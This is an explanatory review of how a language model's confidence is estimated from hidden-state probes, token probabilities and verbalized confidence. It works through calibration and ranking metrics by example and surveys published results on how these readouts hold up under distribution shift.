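# Hidden-State Probes, Token Probabilities and Verbalized Confidence under Distribution Shift

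## What are the three confidence readouts, and how is calibration measured?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It will answer almost any factual question, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. People who rely on its answers therefore want a numerical estimate of the chance that each one is correct. A system can use that estimate to withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a human operator. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) lists this as the first use for measuring uncertainty.

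Researchers can measure a model's confidence in three ways. They can train a small classifier, or probe, on the model's internal activations to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They can use the probabilities that the model computes for the tokens it writes. Or they can ask the model how sure it is. Only the probe learns from graded examples, which can give it an advantage on questions like those in its training set but also makes it dependent on that set. Published findings conflict on how well probes work on other questions, and Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, attribute much of the conflict to differences in how researchers have tested probes.

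### One question, followed through a model

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers), which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The correct answer is Glasgow. In its working, the model settled on York but wrote that it was "not 100% sure". Its final line gave York with a confidence of 85 out of 100. A probe on the model's activations gave York a confidence of 0.665.

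The probe's number comes from a hidden state. As the model processes text, every layer computes a vector of activations at every token position, and that vector is the hidden state h. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers. Xi and colleagues took h from layer 24 at the last token before the answer, when the working is over and the final "York" is still to come. Their probe is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

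Here w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For York, w·h + b must have been about 0.69, because σ(0.69) is about 0.665. To find w and b, Xi and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 training questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and had a second language model grade the answers. They then chose the values that best predicted the grades, with a penalty on large weights, and left the language model itself unchanged.

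Other teams build the probe differently. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, train a small neural network on the last layer, after the model has processed both the question and the proposed answer. Stacey and colleagues average the hidden states over all the tokens of the answer. A probe that uses hidden states from the question alone can at best estimate whether the model will get it right, while one that uses hidden states from the answer can estimate whether that particular answer is correct. Xi and colleagues' probe falls somewhere between, since the model's working usually includes an answer by the point where the probe is applied.

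The second readout needs no training. Before it writes each token, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it did write gives the probability of the whole answer y, given the question x:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(y_L | y₁ … y_(L−1), x)

This product is the maximum sequence probability, or MSP. Vashurin and colleagues report it as an uncertainty, 1 − P(y | x), which reverses the ranking of the answers. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has an MSP of 0.72. Adding tokens lowers the MSP even when each one is highly probable, so an answer with eight tokens at 0.9 each scores only 0.43. Many researchers therefore normalise for length. Kapoor and colleagues take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives 0.85 for the two-token answer and 0.9 for the eight-token one.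 Xi and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of the answer tokens' probabilities. In a reasoning model, any of these scores may be high simply because "York" already appears in the working and the final line only has to copy it.

In a variant of the second readout, the model judges its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model the original question and its proposed answer, then ask whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model gives to option (A). Some probability goes to other tokens, so Kapoor and colleagues divide P(True) by the total probability of the two options. If "True" gets 0.6 and "False" gets 0.2, the score is 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% when the prompt had no worked examples, and that it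 improved with 20 examples.

The third readout, verbalized confidence, is the number the model writes, such as the 85 it wrote after York. Xi and colleagues ask for a score from 1 to 100 in the same reply as the answer. Kapoor and colleagues ask in a second step for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. In both cases a program has to extract the number from the text, and sometimes the text doesn't contain one. Kapoor and colleagues fill in 0.5 when that happens. Xi and colleagues leave such answers out and report how many remain. On NQ-open, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-14B gave a usable score for only 72% of its answers, whereas the probe could score them all. Verbalized confidence does not use the probability the model gave to the tokens "85" as it wrote them.

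### What each readout needs, and what it is a probability of

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compares the practical demands of these methods. The table below follows that comparison and adds the event each number refers to.

| Readout | Access to the model | Graded answers for training | Extra prompt | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Weights, for the hidden states | Yes | No | A correct answer |
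| MSP and its length-normalised forms | Token probabilities | No | No | This exact string of tokens |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | No | Yes | The reply "True" |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | No | Yes | A correct answer, if one takes the text at its word |

In practice, the choice of readout often depends on access, because many commercial models return only text. Mahaut and colleagues note that when a provider hides the token probabilities, one can approximate them by sampling many answers, though this takes more computation. The usual labels don't reliably indicate what access a method needs, because Vashurin and colleagues class any method that uses token probabilities as "white-box", while Kapoor and colleagues class the same methods as "black-box".

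MSP is the probability of a particular string, so correct answers with different wording must share probability. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are both correct answers to one question. Kapoor and colleagues describe adding a synonym of an existing option to a multiple-choice test. A sensible model would split its probability between the two, and each would look less certain than before, even though the model's knowledge of the subject had not changed. Mahaut and colleagues call this a major limitation because sequence probability measures confidence in how a claim is worded.

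The problem nearly disappears when the model picks from lettered options, because each answer is then a single token with no paraphrases. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated in that format. P(True) extends the format to open questions by turning every answer into a choice between two options. It still measures the model's tendency to reply "True", which may not match how often its answers are true. A stated number has no fixed relationship to that frequency either. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the probability of a continuation and the number a model states as separate measurements and does not assume they are equal.

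So the probe is the only one of these readouts built to predict correctness. However, it learns to do this from graded examples, so its reliability depends on how closely those examples resemble the questions at hand.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a confidence score. A score is calibrated if, among all answers that receive a score of p, a share p is correct. It discriminates if correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones, whatever the numbers are. A user needs calibration to know the risk of acting on one answer, but discrimination is enough to discard the worst fifth of a batch.

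A small example illustrates all four common measures. A model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are correct. A probe gives 50 of the answers a score of 0.8, and 40 of these are correct. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.2, and 10 of these are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by score and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

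ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | mean score in bin b − share correct in bin b |

In the example, the upper bin has a mean score of 0.8 and 40 of 50 correct, and the lower bin has a mean score of 0.2 and 10 of 50 correct. Both gaps are 0, so the ECE is 0. ECE can depend on how the bins are chosen. Xi and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each of ten bins, so a small difference between ECE figures from two teams means little. Errors in opposite directions within one bin also cancel out.

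The Brier score avoids bins. With p_i for the score of answer i, and y_i equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, it is the mean squared error:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

The 80 answers on the expected side (correct at 0.8 confidence, incorrect at 0.2) each have a squared error of 0.04, and the other 20 each have 0.64. The Brier score is the mean, 0.16. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would yield 0.25. The Brier score is a fair overall measure because it rewards both calibration and discrimination, but it doesn't show which of the two caused a poor score.

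AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with a tie counted as half:

AUROC = P(p_correct > p_incorrect) + ½ · P(p_correct = p_incorrect)

The example has 50 × 50 = 2,500 such pairs. In 40 × 40 = 1,600 of them, the correct answer has 0.8 and the incorrect one has 0.2. In another 800 the scores tie, and each tie counts as half, which adds 400. The AUROC is (1,600 + 400) / 2,500 = 0.8.

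The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures discrimination by its use. Discard answers one after another, least confident first, and plot the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve, A, is then set against two others, one from discarding at random and one from an oracle that discards the worst answers first:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

A PRR of 0 means no better than random, 1 means as good as the oracle, and negative values mean worse than random. The PRR for the 100 answers is 0.6. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) measures the area under only the first half of the curve, because rejecting more than half of the answers is impractical in most applications. This restriction doesn't change the result in this example. An advantage of PRR over AUROC is that it can use graded quality scores.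 Summaries and long explanations are seldom simply right or wrong, so AUROC requires a cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues object that the choice of cut-off has been "quite arbitrary" in the literature.

Changing the scores in the example, and leaving the answers alone, separates the two virtues:

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
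| 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.295 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The second row ranks the answers in the same order as the first, so AUROC and PRR are the same, but its confidence values are far too high. The third row is perfectly calibrated but is useless for choosing between answers.

Real readouts can also rank forecasts almost equally well but differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the stated probabilities of a model that forecasts events. The AUROC is 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities, but the probe has an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Most of the calibration error in the stated probabilities is at the top of the scale, where forecasts that the model stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

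ECE, the Brier score and AUROC can all mislead in comparisons across datasets. ECE and the Brier score can look excellent where the model is nearly always wrong. In Xi and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B gets 6.6% right on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions. Giving every answer a score of 0.066 would produce an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.06 there, but would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC depends on which pairs of answers are compared. Xi and colleagues sample ten answers to each question and usually pool them all, so the probe can raise its AUROC by telling easy questions from hard ones. When they compare only answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC on Qwen3-14B is 0.65, well below the pooled figures.

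Some researchers instead use the area under the precision-recall curve, which also measures ranking. Its chance level equals the share of correct answers. That share ranged from 0.11 to 0.27 across the models that Mahaut and colleagues tested on one set of questions, so the raw figures are hard to compare between models.

### What can change when the data change

A probe learns from a sample of hidden states, each with a grade. Under distribution shift, the answers it later scores come from a different distribution, which can differ in three ways.

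One kind of distribution shift is a change in the inputs. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a probe uses the hidden states of Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, to predict whether the model's verdict on a program is right. The probe's AUROC is 0.76 when the training and test programs are in the same programming language, and 0.67 when the languages differ. Kapoor and colleagues test input shifts to new subjects, new question formats, and questions with no known answer.

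The share of correct answers can change from one dataset to another. Xi and colleagues train their probe on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B is right about 70% of the time, and also test it on SimpleQA-Verified, where the model is right about 7% of the time. In the example of the 100 answers, a drop in the share of correct answers could leave the ranking intact even though 0.8 and 0.2 no longer matched how often the answers were correct.

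Finally, the relation between hidden states and correctness can change, so activations that accompany correct answers in one dataset may not do so in another. Stacey and colleagues looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They projected its hidden states on TriviaQA questions onto two directions that tracked correctness in the training data. Better and worse answers partly separated when the training data also came from TriviaQA, but largely overlapped when it came from other tasks. Linear probes still did well when trained and tested within each dataset, so the hidden states still carried the information, but along different directions.

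Real datasets seldom isolate one of these shifts. SimpleQA-Verified differs from TriviaQA in both its questions and its difficulty, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that a change of task in their tests usually also changes the domain, difficulty and answer length. It is therefore often more practical to grade shifts by distance. A near shift is a change of dataset within one task, such as from one set of trivia questions to another. A far shift changes the task, the answer format or the subject.

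### Two ways to test a probe under shift

One way to create a distribution shift is to hold the test set fixed and change the probe's training data. Stacey and colleagues do this with six test sets, four for question answering and two for summarisation. For each test set, they train probes on five kinds of data: the test dataset's own training data; a range of other datasets, some of the same task and some not; a single other dataset of the same task; several datasets of different tasks; and a single dataset of a different task. Each setting uses 1,800 training examples. The test answers and their difficulty stay the same, and MSP has no training step, so its result is identical in all five settings. Any change in the comparison therefore comes from the probe. For the same reason, this design cannot be used to measure how a shift affects token probabilities or stated confidence.

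The other way is to train once and change the test data, which is closer to how probes are used in practice. Xi and colleagues train on TriviaQA and test on three other sets of factual questions. Kadavath and colleagues also train on TriviaQA but test on less similar tasks, namely arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Their predictor is similar to a probe, but it takes only the question as input, and they train the whole model along with it. When the test data changes, all the readouts can change at once. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the model's stated confidence involves no training, yet its ECE for Qwen3-14B rises from 0.178 on TriviaQA to 0.529 on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named entities.

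A drop in this second design could therefore mean that the probe transferred badly or that the new questions are harder for any predictor to judge. Comparing the probe with a predictor trained on the new kind of data helps distinguish the two. On story completion, Kadavath and colleagues' predictor reached an AUROC of 0.606 after training on trivia alone and 0.853 after training on all four tasks, so most of the trivia-trained predictor's weakness there came from poor transfer.

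## Which readout is best on data like the probe's training data?

Probes usually beat stated confidence on in-domain data, meaning data of the same kind as the probe's training set. They beat token probabilities less consistently, and published comparisons range from a large lead for probes to a loss. Much of this variation comes from how researchers compute the token probability and whether they let the untrained scores use any labelled data.

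### An early win for probes

In 2024, Mahaut and colleagues compared the readouts on eight open-weight models from the Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 47 billion parameters. One test used statements from T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia. The researchers made a false version of each true statement, for example by replacing France with another country as Victor Hugo's country of birth. They trained a probe, a small neural network, on the layer-24 hidden states of about 54,000 statements and tested it on 13,600 others. The probe beat sequence probability by an average of 0.3 in area under the precision-recall curve, where chance was 0.5. Stated confidence came close to the probe in only one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. In every other comparison, the untrained readouts trailed the probe by at least 0.1.

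The other test used PopQA, a set of 14,000 short questions about people, places and works of varying fame. The probe had to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on 11,000 questions, it again performed best by a wide margin. In seven of the eight models, the untrained scores were close to chance or below it.

This is weaker evidence against token probabilities than it looks. For PopQA, Mahaut and colleagues defined sequence probability as the average log-probability of the question's tokens, which measures how unexpected the question is to the model. It doesn't measure the probability of the answer, so the test doesn't show that a probe beats MSP. For T-REx, the score was the probability of a sentence the researchers had written, which depended on phrasing as well as truth. The probe's lead in ranking also doesn't show that its probabilities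 were accurate. Mahaut and colleagues acknowledged that training gives the probe a clear advantage, and they expected stated confidence to narrow the gap as models became better at following instructions.

### Probes against stated confidence

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) measured both ranking and calibration. Five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered questions from nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. After each answer, Kale asked the model for the probability that its answer was correct. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of that request, just before the model wrote its number, so both readouts came from the same point in the computation. Kale trained the probes on 60% of each sample of 1,800 questions and tested them on the rest.

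| Domain | Probe's AUROC | Lead over stated confidence in AUROC | Reduction in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.756 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.722 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.668 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The probes led in every domain, but part of the difference in ECE comes from the study's design. Kale resampled the data so that neither correct nor incorrect answers made up more than 65% of any set. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on the original questions but 25 points overconfident on the resampled ones. The probe avoids this error because it learns the new share of correct answers from its training set. AUROC doesn't depend on that share, so the probes' lead in ranking is more reliable than their lead in ECE.

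The lead in calibration also depends on the kind of probe. When Kale replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network trained on 600 examples, the network's ECE on factual questions was 0.331, compared with 0.104 for the logistic regression. The stated confidence of the same five models had an average ECE of about 0.27, so the neural network would have been worse calibrated than stated confidence.

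Stated confidence may also look weak here because the models were small. Kale also tested the stated confidence of two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose hidden states aren't available. On mathematics, their stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 and 0.79, higher than the probes achieved on the open models. On factual recall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.08, slightly better than the probes' average, while GPT-5.4 had 0.19. Because the commercial and open models gave different answers, we can't tell from these figures which readout would be better on either commercial model. They do suggest that a probe's lead over stated confidence on an 8-billion-parameter model is a poor predictor of its lead on a stronger one.

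Other work supports the calibration result more clearly than the ranking result. Xi and colleagues found probes far better calibrated than stated confidence on factual questions in two families of reasoning models, but the forecasting probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* had no advantage in AUROC.

### Probes against token probabilities

Kale's comparison has no token-probability baseline, but Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) include one in *Detection Without Correction*. They asked seven models 500 questions from TriviaQA and trained logistic-regression probes with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the questions serves once as the test set. The token score was the length-normalised probability of the whole response. They probed hidden states just before the response and at its first few tokens, and reported results for the best layer and position.

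| Model | Parameters | Answers correct | Probe AUROC | Token-probability AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

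Token probability did best on the five larger models, with the widest margins on the two largest. The abstract gives a gap of 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B, but the two AUROC values differ by 0.101. The probe did slightly better on two models, which answered only 66 and 48 of the 500 questions correctly.

In this comparison, the token score covered the full response, while the probe had hidden states only from its opening. Each probe also had just 400 training questions, compared with 10,000 for Xi and colleagues' probe. Reporting the best of many layers and positions, however, favored the probe. Of the seven models, only Qwen2.5-7B was instruction-tuned, like the models people use, and it is still small. The result shows that a probe can do worse than a token score that needs no training, even on data like the probe's training data, but not that a well-trained probe on a current model would.

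The probe kept one advantage in timing, because it could be used before the model wrote any of its answer, when there were no answer-token probabilities yet. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.630 at that point. A system could use such a score to look up documents before answering, or to decline the question.

The best readout can also depend on the model. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* has the model judge a program with a single token, Yes or No, and uses that token's probability as the token score. One probe uses only a part of the hidden state that controls this answer. The researchers found this part by copying it from one input to another and checking whether the answer changed with it. On Qwen3-Coder, this probe beat the token probability by 0.11 AUROC in-domain. On gpt-oss-20b, no method was clearly best.

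### The same answer can have several token probabilities

A token's probability depends on the text before it, so the same answer has a different score under each prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this matters when researchers compare token probabilities with stated confidence. They tested five open-weight models on four question-answering datasets, 20 settings in all. They prompted each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Then they held the guess, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and computed the guess's token score in different contexts, including the original prompt and the bare question followed by "Answer:".

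| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability in the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than token probability computed after the bare question, but a lower one than token probability computed in the original prompt. The token score ranked answers better in the original prompt in all 20 settings, so changing the prompt must have reordered the answers. The two token scores have almost the same mean ECE, but the bare-question score averaged 0.149 and was too low in 18 settings, while the original-prompt score averaged 0.732 and was too high in all 20.

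Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to give a short guess. When Kim and Kang added it to the plain question, without asking for any confidence, the average AUROC gap went from 0.153 in favour of stated confidence to 0.019 in favour of token probability. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply had little effect.

The choice of which string to score also matters. Some researchers score the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own answer. In the original prompt, doing so lowered the token score by 0.458 on average and moved the ECE gap between the two readouts by 0.224. Using the probability of the first token instead of the length-normalised probability of the whole answer moved the gap between the readouts by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the metric and the prompt. Accepting only exact matches as correct moved the ECE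 gap by 0.181 after the bare question but by 0.005 in the original prompt. When the models chose among lettered options, the same readout had the higher AUROC in every context.

The change of prompt shifted the token score's AUROC by 0.189, more than any gap between probe and token probability in Roy and colleagues' results. A probe may therefore lead by 0.1 because the token score was computed with a badly chosen prompt. Kim and Kang recommend computing the token score in the prompt that produced the answer if the score will be used to decide whether to give that answer. Roy and colleagues used the probabilities from generation, which may help explain why their token scores did so well.

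Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the reply and let the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised the stated confidence by 0.114. Across the datasets, stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for the correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and it was the same for both answers in 46% of pairs.

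Earlier work had found that token probability predicted correctness better than verbalized confidence. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked four models questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, and told them to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. For the token score, they used labelled data from 20% of the questions to fit a cut-off, and counted answers on the confident side as certain. With Llama 2, the label from the token score matched the answer's correctness 73% of the time, compared with 45% for the label the model wrote.

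However, Llama 2 answered only 30% of the questions correctly, so a rule that called every answer uncertain would have matched 70% of the time. The fitted cut-off was close to that rule and called 88% of answers uncertain. Most of its advantage over the model's words therefore came from learning how often the model was wrong. The gain was more substantial for ChatGPT, whose token score matched 67% of the time, compared with 53% for the model's own words and the 58% that the constant rule would have reached.

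### Giving every readout the same labelled data

Ni and colleagues' cut-off involves very little training. A probe gets much more, and training on labelled answers also sets the average level of its probabilities. Stated numbers and token probabilities aren't corrected in this way unless the researcher recalibrates them. Kale, for example, compared trained probes with the models' unadjusted stated scores.

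Platt scaling is a common way to recalibrate. It takes a score s and fits two numbers, a and c, on labelled examples:

p = σ(a·s + c)

If a is positive, the answers stay in the same order, so any gain is in calibration. The formula is the same as a logistic-regression probe's, but with one input instead of several thousand.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, report results before and after this step. They mainly study when to rely on a human judge and when to rely on a model, and they needed confidence scores from Qwen3.5-9B to do this. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the hidden state at the last token of the answer, and compared both with four signals from the model's outputs, including how often it repeated an answer across samples.

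| Signal | ECE, raw | ECE, after Platt scaling | Brier, raw | Brier, after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Answer frequency | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| "Direct mean" | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| "Computed confidence" | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

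Before scaling, the neural-network probe has the lowest ECE and the linear probe has the lowest Brier score. After scaling, all four output signals have a lower ECE than either probe. The linear probe still has the lowest Brier score, but its lead over the best output signal falls from 0.024 to 0.003. Entropy improves most because its raw value isn't meant to be a probability of being correct.

The scaled ECE figures probably understate the calibration error of every signal. Shi and colleagues checked three other models by fitting one scaling curve to all the datasets together. The pooled ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but ECE within single datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, because overconfidence on one dataset cancelled underconfidence on another in the pooled figure. Kim and Kang add that a curve fitted to token scores under one prompt does not carry over to another prompt, so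 the labelled examples used to fit it need to come from the prompt that will be used.

Platt scaling doesn't change ranking, so a fair test of ranking should instead compare the probe with a classifier trained on the same grades but without the hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) makes this comparison on synthetic logic puzzles, using Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer had appeared, predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability alone. But on 1,164 further puzzles, a baseline that combined token probability with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised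 AUROC by about 0.05, and the confidence interval included zero.

Much of the AUROC of Kirin's probe may therefore come from recognising hard questions, but not all of it, since the probe scored a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question 74% of the time. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, which means much of the information was visible in the text.

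*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) runs a similar test on factual questions, comparing hidden-state probes with baselines that use only the prompt, such as its words or the question's category. In predicting correctness, the probe beat the strongest baseline by 2.4 percentage points, which was within the variation between test folds. On questions about obscure facts, it lost by 2.5 points. A probe on the same hidden states had a larger advantage in predicting whether the model would refuse a question or make up an answer, beating the baseline that used the prompt's words by 7.4 points.

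## Do token probabilities overtake probes when the data change?

Token probabilities usually overtake probes on short answers when the shift is more than mild. A probe's in-domain lead is often small, and a change of dataset or task can reduce its performance by several times that lead. The question hardly applies to long answers, because token probabilities fail on them even in-domain. Some probes keep their lead, mainly when the new questions differ from the old ones only in language.

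### Early evidence

The first signs came from work on hallucinations, here meaning statements that the text supplied in the prompt does not support. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-13B write news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions, and trained probes to flag responses that contained hallucinations. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that contained hallucinations with the share of hallucinated responses that were flagged. On restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on the same task had an F1 of 0.86, a probe trained on the other two tasks had 0.71, and the length-normalised probability of the response had 0.72. Random guessing at the best possible rate also scored 0.71, so neither the probe trained on other tasks nor the probability did much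 better than chance. On news summaries, the probe trained on the other tasks scored slightly higher than the probability, at 0.68 against 0.64.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with four models and ten datasets in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. Their best probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained and tested on TriviaQA, had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score that required no training. The probes carried over between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that need different skills from the training task, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, they did no better than scores computed from the model's output probabilities.

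### Five training sets for every test set

ProbeDrift, by Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, is the most thorough test so far. It holds the test answers fixed and changes only the probe's training data, across five settings. For TriviaQA, for example, the in-domain probe learns from 1,800 TriviaQA questions. In the first and mildest shift, the 1,800 examples come from nine other datasets, 200 from each, including science questions, questions about a passage, and summaries. The second shift uses only MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, which counts as the same task. The third changes the task by using three summarisation datasets, and the fourth uses only one, SamSum, which contains summaries of chats.

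The main probe in ProbeDrift is a small neural network that uses hidden states from the language model's middle layer. Stacey and colleagues grade the answers with AlignScore, a separate model that rates from 0 to 1 how well an answer agrees with the reference answer. The table gives the PRR for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. Each figure is an average over three test sets. Short answers average 2 words, and long ones, including the summaries, 37.

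| Probe's training data | Llama, short | Gemma, short | Llama, long | Gemma, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, several tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
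| None (MSP) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

For short answers from Llama, the probe leads MSP by 0.06 in-domain but trails it by 0.11 after the mildest shift and by 0.22 to 0.31 after the larger shifts. The same reversal appears in each of the three short-answer datasets, although on SciQ, a set of science questions, the two are almost level after the mildest shift, at 0.57 and 0.58.

On Gemma, MSP already beats this probe in-domain, so there is no reversal. A few other trained methods beat MSP in-domain, but by at most 0.02. A developer using Gemma for short factual answers would have had little reason to train a probe, even without shift.

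ProbeDrift includes eleven trained methods, so the result doesn't depend on one weak probe. Some of the methods use attention patterns or distances between hidden states, and some incorporate MSP. On short answers, a trained method beats MSP in only one of 88 comparisons across two models and four shifted settings. That method, which combines a probe with MSP, wins by 0.59 to 0.57.

The losses don't grow steadily down the table. For short answers, training on one dataset of the same task is worse than training on a different task, probably because medical questions have less in common with trivia than you would expect from the shared label "question answering". The four settings are therefore better read as different shifts than as increasing degrees of the same one.

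The main results also partly reflect chance, because each comes from a single training run. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the SciQ runs on Llama five times, the probe averaged 0.51 after the mildest shift, a change of dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.07. After a change of task, it averaged 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.10. MSP's 0.58 is about one standard deviation above the probe's average for the change of dataset and nearly three above its average for the change of task. The evidence that MSP overtakes the probe is therefore much stronger for a change of task.

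How much the probe's performance drops depends on the grader. With exact-match grading, the Llama probe falls from 0.70 in-domain to between 0.30 and 0.48, while MSP scores 0.69, so the reversal is just as clear. With GPT-5 as the grader, the probe drops less, and its PRR is still 0.48 after a change to several datasets of another task. That figure isn't comparable with MSP's 0.57, which is based on AlignScore grades.

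MSP needs no training, so it has only one figure per column in ProbeDrift, and token probabilities overtake the probe there only because the probe's score drops below that figure. How well MSP ranks answers does depend on the questions. On Llama, MSP has a PRR of 0.69 on TriviaQA, 0.58 on SciQ and 0.45 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage during a conversation. On the long-answer sets, its PRR ranges from −0.13 to 0.10.

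### Why sequence probability fails on long answers

After a shift, the probe's PRR on long answers is between −0.05 and 0.12, and MSP's is at or below zero. The probe usually scores slightly higher, but neither ranking is useful.

Length is one cause, because every extra token lowers the MSP. This matters little for answers of one to three words, but when summaries vary in length, ranking them by MSP can mostly mean ranking them by length.

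Length is not the whole problem, since normalising for it does not solve it. Stacey and colleagues also tested perplexity, a length-normalised score, and its average PRR on long answers was 0.03 for Llama and 0.01 for Gemma. On SciQ, where answers average 1.5 words, normalising lowered Llama's PRR from 0.58 to 0.20.

A further cause is dilution, since most tokens in a long answer have little to do with whether it is correct. Suppose an answer has two tokens that name a person and 38 tokens of ordinary wording, each with a probability of 0.99. If the model gives each name token 0.9, the geometric mean over the whole answer is 0.985. If it is guessing and gives each name token 0.3, the mean is still 0.933. A threefold difference in the probability of the name tokens changes the mean by only about 5%, and a small change in style can outweigh that. If the confident answer used slightly less predictable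 wording, with 0.92 per ordinary token, its mean would be 0.919, and it would rank below the guess.

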